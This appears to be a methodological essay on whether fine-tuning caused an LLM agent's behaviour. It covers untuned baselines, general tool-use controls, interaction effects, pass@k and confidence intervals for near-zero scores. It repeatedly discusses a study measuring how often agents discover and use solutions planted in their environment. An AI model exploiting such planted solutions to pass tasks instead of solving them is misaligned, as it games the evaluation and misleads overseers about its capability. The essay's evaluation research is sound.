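# Did fine-tuning cause the agent's behaviour? General tool-use controls, untuned baselines and near-zero scores

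## What it means to attribute an agent's behaviour to its training

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. An agent, as the term is used here, is a language model running inside a program that carries out the commands the model writes, on a computer or a website, and returns the results as more text for the model to continue. Developers make agents largely by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller and more specific body of data. If the fine-tuned model then repairs software, or looks through an unfamiliar file system before starting work, it may have learned to do so from the new data. Or the earlier model may already have been able to do these things, or nearly able, and fine-tuning removed an obstacle.

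Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with limited resources may be able to bring out a model's latent capability with little data and computing, whereas a capability the model lacks sets a higher and more predictable barrier.

### From text predictor to agent

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. The resulting pretrained base model continues documents but has no particular habit of answering questions. Instruction tuning teaches that habit with examples of requests paired with good responses. Agent training then has the model study examples of working in an environment over many steps, or practise doing so.

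Agents are trained on trajectories. Each trajectory is the full record of one run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned. For software tasks, *daVinci-Dev* (2026) defines a trajectory as a problem description, the state of the code, a sequence of action–observation pairs, and a mark for success or failure.

Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories trains the model to reproduce recorded runs. It minimises −log p(y|x), where x is everything in the record so far and y is what the agent wrote next, which makes the recorded move more probable. Developers normally leave the environment's replies out of the loss, because the model should learn to act rather than to predict those replies. The records usually come from a stronger teacher model. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used mainly GPT-4 as the teacher and started from 35,341 task instructions.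 It kept 1,866 trajectories, and for most tasks it kept only those with a perfect score.

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts, a grader assigns each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. A common version maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, β·KL(q‖p₀), which grows as the trained model q drifts from the model p₀ it started as. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject the inference that supervised fine-tuning copies while reinforcement learning discovers, because the method alone does not show where a behaviour came from. The teacher trajectories used in supervised fine-tuning can contain behaviour that the student would never have produced, and reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only amplify what the student already did occasionally.

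A model can only emit tokens, so it needs tool calls and a harness to act. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for example a terminal and the command to run in it. The harness is the software around the model. It holds the prompts and tool formats, reads each tool call, executes it, appends the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model makes no more tool calls. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" only for the execution environment and the grading, and calls the loop and its prompts the "scaffold".

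Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes benchmark scores as belonging to the model and harness together, and gives an example from NVIDIA's Polar project. One model's score on SWE-bench Verified (a test of repairing real software issues) rose from 3.8 to 26.4 percent when it was trained with reinforcement learning through an unfamiliar harness. With the same tasks and training method, its score through a familiar harness rose from 34.6 to 35.2 percent. Before any of this training, the same weights therefore scored 3.8 percent in the unfamiliar harness and 34.6 percent in the familiar one.

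### What "base model" refers to

Any claim about what fine-tuning added depends on what the model was beforehand. "Base model" should mean a pretrained model with no instruction or agent training, but researchers often use it for whatever model they started from. Zeng and colleagues call the chat version of Llama 2 their base model, and chose it because it follows instructions better than the pretrained version. In Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, the "base" agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with directions for using a search tool in its prompt. Engländer and colleagues list GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b under "Base models" in their results, where GLM-4.7 resolves 63.1 percent of SWE-bench Verified. They then write in their discussion that base models cannot operate as agents, using the term in a different sense.

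*GAMEGO* (2026), a project on agents that build video games, separates the two with an ablation. It fine-tunes a raw pretrained Qwen3.5 model and compares the result with both the raw model and the official post-trained version on the same 124 tasks.

Even a model without instruction tuning may have been trained on agent data. Pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent trajectories, but several developers now add a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe that draws a tenth of its midtraining tokens from a corpus of over one million agent trajectories, which contain some 30 million tool calls and include general tool use. The effect of these trajectories persists after later training. A model midtrained with them scored 63.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified after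 supervised fine-tuning, compared with 60.5 percent for the same model midtrained without them and fine-tuned identically.

"Starting model" is a safer term than "untuned baseline" for the model as it stood just before the fine-tuning under study. An untuned baseline has not had that fine-tuning, but it may have had much other training. If an earlier stage already produced the behaviour, the new data will appear to contribute little.

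### Attribution as a comparison between training runs

Attributing a behaviour to a set of training data means claiming that the model would have behaved differently without those data. To test this claim, researchers train two copies of the same starting model on different data and keep everything else the same, including the harness and the test tasks. NVIDIA's two midtraining runs are an example.

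For agents there are usually two ingredients. General tool-use data (G) show a model calling varied tools, without aiming at the domain of the test. Task-specific data (T) come from that domain or from the same kind of task. Two ingredients give four possible arms: the untuned starting model, G alone, T alone, and G+T. If Y stands for the average score of an arm, the effect of the task data on top of the general data is

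Y(G+T) − Y(G).

This is the right quantity for someone who will train on general data anyway and wants to know what the task data add. Measuring it takes only two arms, but each missing arm leaves a question unanswered. Without the untuned model, one cannot tell whether the general data helped, harmed or had no effect, and a harmed control makes the task data look better than they are. Without the model trained only on G, the gain of G+T over the untuned model could reflect domain knowledge, general skill at calling tools, or both. Without G+T, one cannot rule out that any tool-use data might have produced the same gain as T alone. Without the model trained only on T, one cannot tell whether the task data needed the general data to work.

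That last question concerns interaction, in the statistical sense: whether the effect of one ingredient depends on the presence of the other. The measure is

[Y(G+T) − Y(G)] − [Y(T) − Y(untuned)],

and it takes all four arms. Engländer and colleagues, for instance, report only G and G+T, so their design leaves it unknown. Two other studies, both with models of about seven billion parameters, do allow the calculation. The first two columns of figures below come from Zeng and colleagues, whose scores are weighted averages on a scale where 1 is the mean of the models they tested. The last is the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved in Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*.

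| | Agent tasks covered by T | Other agent tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| G | 0.38 | 0.64 | 8.6 |
| T | 1.34 | 0.09 | 11.0 |
| G+T | 1.96 | 0.67 | 11.0 |
| Effect of T without G | +1.15 | −0.29 | +9.2 |
| Effect of T on top of G | +1.58 | +0.03 | +2.4 |
| Interaction | +0.43 | +0.32 | −6.8 |

The middle column shows most clearly how the measured effect depends on the baseline. A researcher with only the untuned and T arms would report that agent trajectories harm performance on unfamiliar tasks, while one with only G and G+T would report that they make almost no difference. Both would be right about their own comparison. The pattern does not hold at every model size: for the 70-billion-parameter model, the two effects on other agent tasks are +0.36 and +0.42, so the interaction is close to zero.

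The sign reverses in the last column. Either kind of data alone raises the model's score well above 1.8 percent, and adding the second kind raises it little further. A plausible reason is that both kinds correct the same failure, which is submitting an empty patch that leaves the code unchanged. The untuned model did this in 45.8 percent of runs, compared with 22.6 percent with G, 10.6 percent with T and 12.6 percent with both. The remaining effect of 2.4 points is also small for a benchmark of 500 tasks, since its standard error is about 1.9 points if the two arms are treated as independent samples.

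Neither study's G is quite general tool-use data. Zeng and colleagues used ordinary chat conversations, which contain no agent work, while Zhu and colleagues used trajectories of a coding agent building software projects, which is close to the tested domain. The closer G is to the test, the less T can add. Zhu and colleagues also used more data for G+T (493 trajectories) than for G (280), so some of any gain could come from the extra training alone. A control with extra general data, up to the same total, would remove that doubt.

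Other results on mixing conflict. *AgentBank* (2024), which used over 50,000 trajectories, explicitly contradicts the finding in the middle column, reporting that training on trajectories alone improved performance on unseen tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026) supports the older result, reporting that agent-only fine-tuning degraded interaction, while training on general and agent data together gave much better agents. These results don't seem to provide a general rule, so a study of interaction has to run the arms itself.

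### Taught, elicited or enabled

If all four arms exist and the task data have a large effect, then the data caused the behaviour in the sense that it would not have appeared without them. How they caused it is still an open question.

For example, an agent might be working at a terminal in a directory that contains an oddly named file. To open the file, it must list the directory with a valid command and then decide that the file is worth reading. It opens the file in 1 percent of runs before fine-tuning and in 48 percent afterwards. At least three explanations could account for this increase.

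In one case, the starting model can list directories but ignores odd files and is not inclined to open them under any prompt. Training on trajectories in which a teacher opens such files then *teaches* the model to do the same.

In another case, the starting model can also list directories, and it readily opens odd files when the prompt urges it to look around, but it rarely does so otherwise. The training trajectories show careful work and contain no odd files. After training, the model looks around without being asked, so the data *elicited* an ability the model already had.

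In the third, the starting model would open the odd file half the time if it saw it, but it issues a valid command to list files in only 2 percent of runs, so its overall rate of opening the file is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Fine-tuning on routine terminal work raises valid listing to 96 percent and the overall rate to 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48. The model still opens the file half the time when it sees it, so the data *enabled* the behaviour by supplying a prerequisite.

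If general data alone leave the rate at 1 percent, Y(G+T) − Y(G) is 47 points in each history. To tell the histories apart, one has to intervene on the steps, for example by giving the starting model a finished directory listing and watching what it does next. Donoway and colleagues make the general point that a latent capability may look the same as an absent one if one compares only demonstrated behaviour.

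Much of the literature uses two categories, but this example needs three. Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation by whether a behaviour was already within a model's "accessible support", meaning what the model can practically produce on a finite budget of sampling and search. Some behaviours are common, some are rare but reachable with repeated sampling, and some are behind a barrier of improbable intermediate steps. At 1 percent, opening the file is rare but reachable. If only one command in a million had been valid, opening the file would have been behind a barrier, and training that brought it within reach would count as creation, even though the model had been ready to open the file all along.

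Zeng and colleagues found that untuned Llama 2 scored near zero on most of the tasks their data covered, often because it produced invalid actions or repeated itself endlessly. They suggest that the model already had agent abilities and that tuning activated them. But a model that lacked a prerequisite for the tasks could also produce invalid actions. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, the smallest model's score rose from 2 to 84 percent after tuning. The training data included 336 successful demonstrations from that environment, so tuning may also have simply taught the model the task.

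### Success, exploration and repeated attempts

The file example concerns an agent's tendency to explore, meaning what it examines without being told to. This is separate from task success, which is evidence of capability. An agent can finish a task by a fixed routine without looking at anything unexpected, or read every file and still fail. A model that cannot issue commands will score zero for both exploration and success, but the exploration score doesn't show what the model would do if it were shown a directory listing. Some experiments therefore plant a solution in the environment and record whether the agent uses it.

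Capability itself needs more than a single attempt to measure, because agents behave differently from run to run. The usual statistic is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Researchers run n attempts at a task, with n at least k, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 0.67; on average it comes out too low. When k exceeds the number of failures, every possible set includes a success and pass@k is 1. A benchmark score is the average over tasks.

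Pass@k measures different things at small and large k. Suppose two agents each attempt two tasks ten times. One agent succeeds five times on each task, while the other succeeds ten times on the first and never on the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but their pass@10 scores are 100 and 50 percent. Zhai and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish capability expansion, where training lets an agent solve problems it previously could not solve in any number of attempts, from efficiency improvement, where it solves the same problems more reliably. The formula also works when c counts something other than successes. Engländer and colleagues use it to count the runs in which an agent came across a planted solution, and separately those in which it used one.

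## Training on general tool-use data alone as the control

Developers usually add general data to agent training for a practical reason, and only later does someone train on those data alone to obtain a control. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of trajectories may overfit, which means that it learns the particulars of those examples and does worse on new cases. It may also forget skills that the trajectories never exercise, because the training loss gives no credit for keeping them. General examples restore that credit. Zeng and colleagues weight the two kinds of data against each other, which as a loss to minimise is

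J = −η · E_task[log p(y|x)] − (1 − η) · E_general[log p(y|x)],

where E is an average over the examples of each kind and η is the weight of the task data. With η = 1 the model trains on task data alone, and with η = 0 it becomes the general-only control. Zeng and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.1 on their smallest model and chose 0.2, so ordinary conversations carried four-fifths of the weight.

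In their results, adding general data prevented the forgetting caused by training on agent trajectories alone. The 7-billion-parameter model's combined score for knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation fell from 0.63 to 0.22 with trajectories alone, but stayed at 0.63 with the mixture. The 70-billion-parameter model lost less, falling from 0.95 to 0.83 with trajectories alone, and scored 0.96 with the mixture.

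Broad, well-written general data is enough to protect old skills. A control, however, should resemble the task data in every respect except the one being tested, since any other difference will also affect the comparison. A mixture designed to protect old skills may therefore make a poor control.

### What the control holds fixed

A control trained only on general data can use the same starting model, general examples and optimiser settings as the mixed run, but it can't also match the amount of training. If half the mixed run's data is general, the control trains for half as long. Adding more general data makes the runs equally long, but gives the control more general training than the mixed model had. Running both versions would show whether the choice matters.

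Task trajectories also contain things that have little to do with the domain, such as the reasoning style of a particular teacher model. The teacher usually works in a particular harness, often the one used in the test, so the student also practises that harness's tool formats. This can have a large effect on scores. When Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in a shopping benchmark in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, the score of Zeng and colleagues' smallest agent dropped from 55.2 to below 3.

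The trajectories also differ in length. Those that Zeng and colleagues collected average about five turns, where a turn is one message from the model with its reasoning and action. A successful run on a software-repair benchmark can take more than sixty turns. A model trained only on short exchanges may fail a long task because it loses track of its own work, even if it has good domain knowledge.

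### The Engländer experiment

Engländer and colleagues used a general-only control in their study of whether agents exploit solutions planted in their environment. Their starting model was a version of Command A Reasoning, a 111-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning to improve its instruction following. From it they made three task-trained models:

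- T-Bench-SFT learned from tasks resembling those of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work such as file manipulation and system administration. An outside vendor supplied the tasks.
- AppWorld-SFT learned from the training portion of AppWorld, in which an agent does everyday digital chores by calling the programming interfaces of nine simulated apps.
- SWE-Bench-SFT learned from SWE-smith, a collection of software-engineering tasks.

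The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, set to high reasoning effort. It attempted every training task five times in Terminus 1, the default agent program of Terminal-Bench. The researchers kept only the shortest successful trajectory for each task and dropped the tasks that the teacher never solved. They chose the number of epochs, or passes through the data, so that each model would train on roughly 30,000 turns of task data.

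| | T-Bench-SFT | AppWorld-SFT | SWE-Bench-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of task data | 14,005 | 15,841 | 21,424 |
| Epochs | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Turns × epochs | 28,010 | 31,682 | 32,136 |
| Benchmark | Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
| pass@1, task-trained model (%) | 28.0 | 43.8 | 34.1 |
| pass@1, general-only control (%) | 5.12 | 0.18 | not reported |

The researchers also added a general-purpose tool-use mixture to each run, at a ratio of 1:1, to prevent overfitting to the task data. They trained the control on that mixture alone. They do not state how long the control trained, or whether the ratio counts turns, examples or tokens.

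Subtracting the control's score leaves 22.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 43.6 on AppWorld. These gaps are much larger than the variation between training runs. Across three random seeds, T-Bench-SFT scored between 27.6 and 28.4 percent, and AppWorld-SFT between 42.5 and 44.7 percent.

The score difference between the fine-tuned agent and the control includes the effect of the rule for choosing trajectories, because the control isn't trained on the trajectories that rule selects. This effect can be large. When Zeng and colleagues skipped their filter for successful trajectories, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.34 instead of 1.96 on the tasks its training covered. Removing all the general data had lowered the score by the same amount. Keeping the shortest success probably also affects exploration, since a run in which the teacher reads an unrelated file takes more turns and is less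 likely to be selected.

### From the control score to a cause

Engländer and colleagues conclude that the near-zero baseline "confirms" that their fine-tuned models' agentic capability and environmental curiosity are attributable to the task-specific data. Environmental curiosity is their term for recognising and investigating observations that are unexpected but relevant. The argument has several premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

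One premise is that a model trained only on the general data can't do the tasks. Even if such low rates are imprecise, the control clearly succeeds far less often than the task-trained models on the two benchmarks where the researchers tested it. They give no control score for SWE-bench Verified to subtract from SWE-Bench-SFT's 34.1 percent.

The argument also assumes that the control differs from the other models only in the task data. This is true only if "task data" includes the teacher reasoning, Terminus format, long trajectories and possibly extra training, as well as the tasks themselves. The published scores can't separate the effect of knowing about terminals or AppWorld's apps from the effects of these other differences.

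The comparison with the control also assumes that the general data did no harm. Checking this requires the untuned starting model's score, which the paper does not report. The omission matters because Cohere announced Command A Reasoning as a model for AI agents, so the starting model may well have had some ability on these tasks. Some untuned models do score well on agent tasks. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports an untuned average of 47.0 percent for Qwen3.5-27B on a later version of Terminal-Bench. If, for illustration, Cohere's model had scored 20 percent on AppWorld before this training, the general mixture would have lowered its score to 0.18 percent. The mixed run would then have gained 23.8 points over the starting model. Its 43.6-point gain over the control would still be correct, but almost half of that gain would be recovery from damage done by the general data.

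The step from capability to curiosity is the weakest. The researchers do not report how often the control discovered or used planted solutions. A low success rate can't substitute for these figures, because in their own results AppWorld-SFT solves more AppWorld tasks than T-Bench-SFT does but uses the planted solution less often.

Other parts of the paper are also hard to reconcile with the claim about curiosity. Giving SWE-Bench-SFT an editing tool that wasn't in its fine-tuning data made it less likely to use a solution it had found, and the researchers suggest that the habits responsible come from pretraining. They also leave open whether later training suppresses a curiosity that pretraining produced or whether curiosity never emerges at all, so the control can't have shown where curiosity comes from.

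The comparison still supports a narrower conclusion about capability. Given this starting model and general mixture, adding the task package caused the models to succeed at tasks they would otherwise almost always have failed. The package may have taught the skill, elicited it or enabled it. Drawing even this narrower conclusion about curiosity would require the control's discovery and interaction rates.

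### How other studies used general data

The study by Zeng and colleagues includes all the arms missing here, although its general data were conversations. On agent tasks outside the training set, the 7-billion-parameter model gained almost as much from those conversations alone as from the full mixture. At 13 billion parameters, the general-only model scored slightly higher than the mixed one, 0.81 against 0.78. Adding agent trajectories clearly helped only at 70 billion parameters, where the mixture scored 1.40 and conversations alone scored 0.98. Zeng and colleagues speculate that a model may need to be a certain size to generalise to new agent tasks.

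The mixture's small advantage at 7 billion parameters is probably overstated. Zeng and colleagues tried values of η from 0, which is the general-only model, to 1, and chose 0.2 because it gave the best results on these same tasks. The mixture was therefore selected for outscoring the alternatives, including the general-only model, so its lead of 0.03 is weak evidence that agent trajectories helped on unfamiliar tasks.

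Training a model on general data alone does little to show what caused an agent's behaviour unless the model is also tested on agent tasks. *Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined the trajectories of Zeng and colleagues with a much larger set of tool-use examples, and mixed the result 1:1 with conversations. It also trained on general data alone, but reports that comparison only for general benchmarks, where the differences are small. With general data alone, the smallest model scored 50.0 percent on a knowledge test and 15.1 percent on a coding test, compared with 49.7 and 15.5 percent with the mixture. This is good evidence that the agent data did not displace general skills. The same model's average on unfamiliar agent tasks rose from 27.2 to 41.7 with the full method, but the conversations could account for some of that rise.

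Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation on the task data to test the effect of each part, which a general-only control can't do. They rewrote the trajectories as dialogue, divided them by skill, and halved each portion in turn. The skills were reasoning, choosing a function, filling in its arguments, and following the required format. Halving the reasoning examples lowered the score on a tool-use test from 64.9 to 63.8, whereas halving the format examples raised it to 65.9. Differences of about a point could be noise, since the paper reports no repeated runs. Still, the result agrees with their observation that the training loss falls much faster on format than on content. If a model learns the format from relatively few examples, even a small amount of task data could supply the prerequisite that a general-only control lacks.

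*ZGCM-1*, a report on an open 7-billion-parameter model, is less direct evidence against agent-only training than its headline finding suggests. It compares a model trained first on general data and then on agent data with one trained on both kinds throughout. Both models therefore received general data, and they differed in whether it was still present during agent training. The comparison is relevant to forgetting, but it does not replace a test of a model trained without general data. The report also gives no scores for the two schedules.

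In the same project, general examples made up 96.46 percent of the fine-tuning corpus, but the remainder included about 60,000 software-engineering trajectories as well as terminal work. The project's best audited results were only 2 of 50 tasks on a subset of SWE-bench Verified and 2 of 89 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. So a model can be trained on task-specific data and still score close to zero. Engländer and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their task-trained models succeed, which shows that the task data were sufficient in their setting, something the control's score alone would not have shown.

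### What an interaction does to the subtraction

When the two kinds of data affect each other, the subtraction gives the whole of their joint effect to the task data. Let u be the score of the untuned model, g the gain from general data alone, t the gain from task data alone, and i the interaction between them. Then

Y(G+T) = u + g + t + i and Y(G) = u + g,

so that

Y(G+T) − Y(G) = t + i.

Removing the general data instead gives Y(G+T) − Y(T) = g + i. Each kind of data is credited with all of i, so the two contributions add up to the total gain plus i. Zeng and colleagues' results on the agent tasks covered by their training show how large this double counting is.

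| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain of G+T over the untuned model | 1.77 | 1.91 | 2.28 |
| Task data on top of general data (t + i) | 1.58 | 1.68 | 1.56 |
| General data on top of task data (g + i) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Sum of these two contributions | 2.20 | 2.22 | 1.64 |
| Interaction (i) | +0.43 | +0.31 | −0.64 |

For the smaller models, the two contributions add up to more than the total gain, and for the largest they add up to less. A general-only control provides only the row for task data on top of general data, where the gain is nearly the same at 7 and 70 billion parameters. Without any general data, the trajectories raised the smaller model's score by 1.15 and the larger model's by 2.20, a difference that does not appear in that row.

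Forgetting is a plausible explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model lost most of its general skill when it trained on trajectories alone, so the conversations may have preserved abilities it needed to use what it learned from the trajectories. The largest model lost little general skill, and it performed almost as well after training on trajectories alone as after training on the mixture.

One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages each ingredient's contribution over both orders of adding them. The task data's share is then t + i/2, about 1.37 for the smallest model and 1.88 for the largest, and the two ingredients' shares add up to the total. The even split of the interaction is a convention, not an explanation of why the interaction occurs.

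In the Engländer experiment, the interaction i is unknown, and the published scores are compatible with both a small and a large value. The researchers added general data because they expected training on the task data alone to give worse results, which amounts to expecting a positive interaction. If the untuned model had scored zero on AppWorld and a task-only model 40 percent, the interaction would be 3.6 points, and the usual practice of attributing the effect to the task data would be nearly right. If the task-only model had instead scored 10 percent, the interaction would be 33.6 points, and most of the measured effect would depend on having both kinds of data.

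### Controls that change less at once

Some recent studies come closer to isolating a single difference between training runs. *OpenVisTool* (2026) trained four versions of a model that uses tools to inspect images, all with the same training budget. For the control, the developers kept the questions from the full training set and generated new answers without tool calls. Every version trained with tool calls beat this control. Because the questions and the budget stayed the same, neither exposure to difficult questions nor longer training can explain the gain. A terminal agent could not have quite the same control, since most of its tasks are impossible without commands.

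Another approach is to remove one domain at a time. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) combined 1,000 verified trajectories from each of eight domains with 2,000 general ones, then removed each domain in turn and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the rest. Scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench were lower after every removal. Every run kept the general trajectories and most of the terminal ones, so the training sets differed much less than they would in a comparison with general data alone. But each removal also cut the training set from 10,000 examples to 9,000. Replacing the missing 1,000 with examples from the other domains would show whether the domain itself mattered.

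Zhu and colleagues instead added data from related tasks. Adding general coding trajectories to issue-repair ones had not raised their score on SWE-bench Verified, but a larger mixture that also included trajectories for reproducing issues and generating whole libraries scored considerably higher. However, the larger mixture also meant more training. Data from related tasks has no obvious place in a subtraction that divides data only into general and task-specific.

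A closer control for Engländer and colleagues' study would be a model trained on the same number of Terminus trajectories from the same teacher, but in another domain. Their other task-trained models come close to this. One of them, AppWorld-SFT, scores 24.8 percent on Terminal-Bench, compared with 28.0 percent for the model trained on Terminal-Bench-like tasks and 5.12 percent for the control trained only on general tool-use data.

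## What a near-zero control score can and cannot show

The general-only control in the study by Engländer and colleagues succeeded in 5.12 percent of attempts on Terminal-Bench and 0.18 percent on AppWorld. The general data alone therefore did not produce success on these tasks in the Terminus harness, so practice at calling varied tools can't account for the 28.0 and 43.8 percent that the task-trained models reached. The low scores also make it unlikely that either benchmark is so easy, or so loosely graded, that any model with some tool training would pass.

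The scores don't show why the control fails. A run succeeds only if many things go right, and a failed run lowers the pass rate by the same amount whichever of them went wrong.

### Ways for a run to fail

Terminus gives the model one tool, which takes a list of keystrokes and the number of seconds to wait after each. The harness types the keystrokes exactly as the model wrote them, so even the right command never runs if the model leaves off the newline at the end.

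Some models fail before that, because they never make the call. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 200 tool-calling failures by three small models. In about 68 percent of them, the model answered in prose when it should have called a tool. In the rest, it attempted a call but got the tool's name or the call's structure wrong. If the harness treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the run, answering in prose also ends the run early. Other weak agents keep going until they reach the step limit. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents working in many languages, such runs made up 43 percent of one small model's failures.

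The terminal format may also be unfamiliar. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran three models in four harnesses on the same 100 terminal tasks. GLM-5.2, a frontier model, scored best in Terminus 2, a later version of the harness discussed here. Tmax-9B, a small model trained for terminal work, scored worst there, with 47.1 percent compared with 57.7 percent in its best harness. Suvarna and colleagues think this is probably because small models struggle to send keystrokes to a live terminal and to follow complex tool formats. Large models can have similar trouble with a harness. gpt-oss-120b resolved 45.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified in Terminus but 5.8 percent in SWE-agent, although its working tool was a bash shell in both. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, attribute pretrained base models' near-zero scores on whole coding tasks to an inability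 to operate the harness.

A control may also lack domain knowledge. AppWorld has 457 endpoints (functions that a program can call) across its nine apps, and an agent may have to log in to the phone app for an access token before it can look up a contact. A model that doesn't know this can learn it from the help pages during the run, though this takes extra steps. The remaining possibility is real inability, where the model issues valid commands, reads the right documentation and still can't work out what to do.

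The published scores narrow these possibilities a little. The control solved some Terminal-Bench tasks and used the same tool on AppWorld, so it can produce valid calls at least some of the time. The format doesn't prevent it from working altogether, though it could still prevent it from completing longer tasks. A score near zero also doesn't imply that a model is unable to do the tasks. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b scored 3.16 percent on AppWorld, below the control's score on Terminal-Bench. At high effort, the same weights scored 40.5 percent.

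### Floor effects and long tasks

Cohen (1995), in *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, defines a floor effect as performance that is nearly as bad as possible in both the treatment and control conditions. Cohen attributes the effect to the choice of test problems. A program that scores at the floor may be poor in general, or the problems may be too hard to reveal what it can do.

In the Engländer experiment, only the control scores near zero, so the gap between it and the task-trained models is not an artefact. The near-zero score becomes a problem when we compare the control with another model that also fails, as the untuned starting model might, or when we ask how much ability the control lacked.

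A model can score near zero on a long task even if it usually succeeds at each step. If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and one failure ruins the run, then the probability of success is rⁿ. Over 30 steps, that is about 4 percent at 0.9 per step, 0.12 percent at 0.8, and about one in a billion at 0.5. Training that raised a model's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 per step would be a large improvement, but 570 runs of the trained model would still have only about an even chance of including at least one success.

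The same formula can be used to estimate reliability per step from a final score. Successful runs by gpt-oss-120b average 26.2 turns on Terminal-Bench and 29.6 on AppWorld. If every AppWorld task took 30 steps, the control's score of 0.18 percent would correspond to a reliability of about 0.81 per step, and the task-trained model's 43.8 percent to about 0.97. If every Terminal-Bench task took 26 steps, the control's reliability would be about 0.89 and the task-trained model's about 0.95. The differences in final score, 44 points on AppWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench, could therefore come from differences of 16 and 6 points per step.

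These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Real agents often notice a failed command and try again, which breaks the assumption that one failure ruins the run. An agent that errs on 10 percent of its steps but repairs half of those errors has an effective reliability of 95 percent per step, which raises its success rate over 30 steps from 4 percent to 21 percent. A control that scores near zero might therefore lack mainly the habit of checking and retrying. Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands the tool format will probably get it wrong at every step.

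When success rates are near zero, telling two models apart also takes many runs. Suppose the untuned model's true success rate on AppWorld were 1 percent and the control's were 0.2 percent, so that training on the general data had eliminated four-fifths of the successes. By the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, an experiment would need roughly 1,500 independent runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and Engländer and colleagues probably had 570.

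### The counts behind the percentages

The paper doesn't give the control's counts, but one can infer them. Engländer and colleagues made ten attempts at each task, and their version of Terminal-Bench has 80 tasks. If the control also had ten attempts per task, it had 800 runs, and its score of 5.12 percent fits 41 successes (41/800 = 5.125 percent). Nearly all the pass@10 scores on AppWorld are multiples of 1/57, which suggests 57 tasks and therefore 570 runs. The control's score of 0.18 percent would then fit exactly one success.

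The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 percent interval for one success in 570 runs from about 0.004 to 0.97 percent. It contains every success rate p that could plausibly have produced that count. At the lower end, the chance of one or more successes is 2.5 percent, so 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁷⁰ = 0.025. At the upper end, the chance of one success or none is 2.5 percent, so (1 − p)⁵⁷⁰ + 570p(1 − p)⁵⁶⁹ = 0.025. For 41 successes in 800, the same method gives 3.7 to 6.9 percent.

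The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.17 to 0.52 percent for AppWorld, where the lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low. In simulations of small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that Bayesian and Wilson intervals stay much closer to their stated coverage than intervals based on this normal approximation. The problem here is too few successes rather than too few runs, but a Wilson interval is still the remedy, and it gives 0.03 to 0.99 percent.

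All these intervals treat the runs as independent, but ten attempts at one task tend to have similar outcomes because they share its difficulty. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than from inconsistency within a task. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, reports a value of 0.48 in a pilot. With m attempts per task and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. For ten attempts and a correlation of 0.48, this factor is 5.3, so 800 runs would carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. The correlation could be quite different when scores are near zero.

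Results from Engländer and colleagues suggest that successes can cluster strongly on a few tasks. With low reasoning effort on AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b scored 3.16 percent for pass@1 and 10.53 percent for pass@10, which fits 18 successes on only 6 of the 57 tasks. Successes scattered at random would have covered about 16 tasks.

One success is too few to estimate how strongly the control's AppWorld runs cluster by task, but counting tasks instead of runs avoids this problem. The control solved 1 of the 57 tasks at least once. If the 57 are a random sample of similar tasks, the exact interval for the share it would solve at least once in ten attempts is 0.04 to 9.4 percent. This is a weaker claim than a success rate below 1 percent, but it holds however strongly attempts at the same task are correlated.

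### How many tasks the control can solve

The control succeeded once on AppWorld, so it solved one task and its pass@10 is 1.8 percent, compared with 62.0 percent for the task-trained model. On Terminal-Bench, the 41 successes could cover anywhere from 5 to 41 tasks, because no task can account for more than ten.

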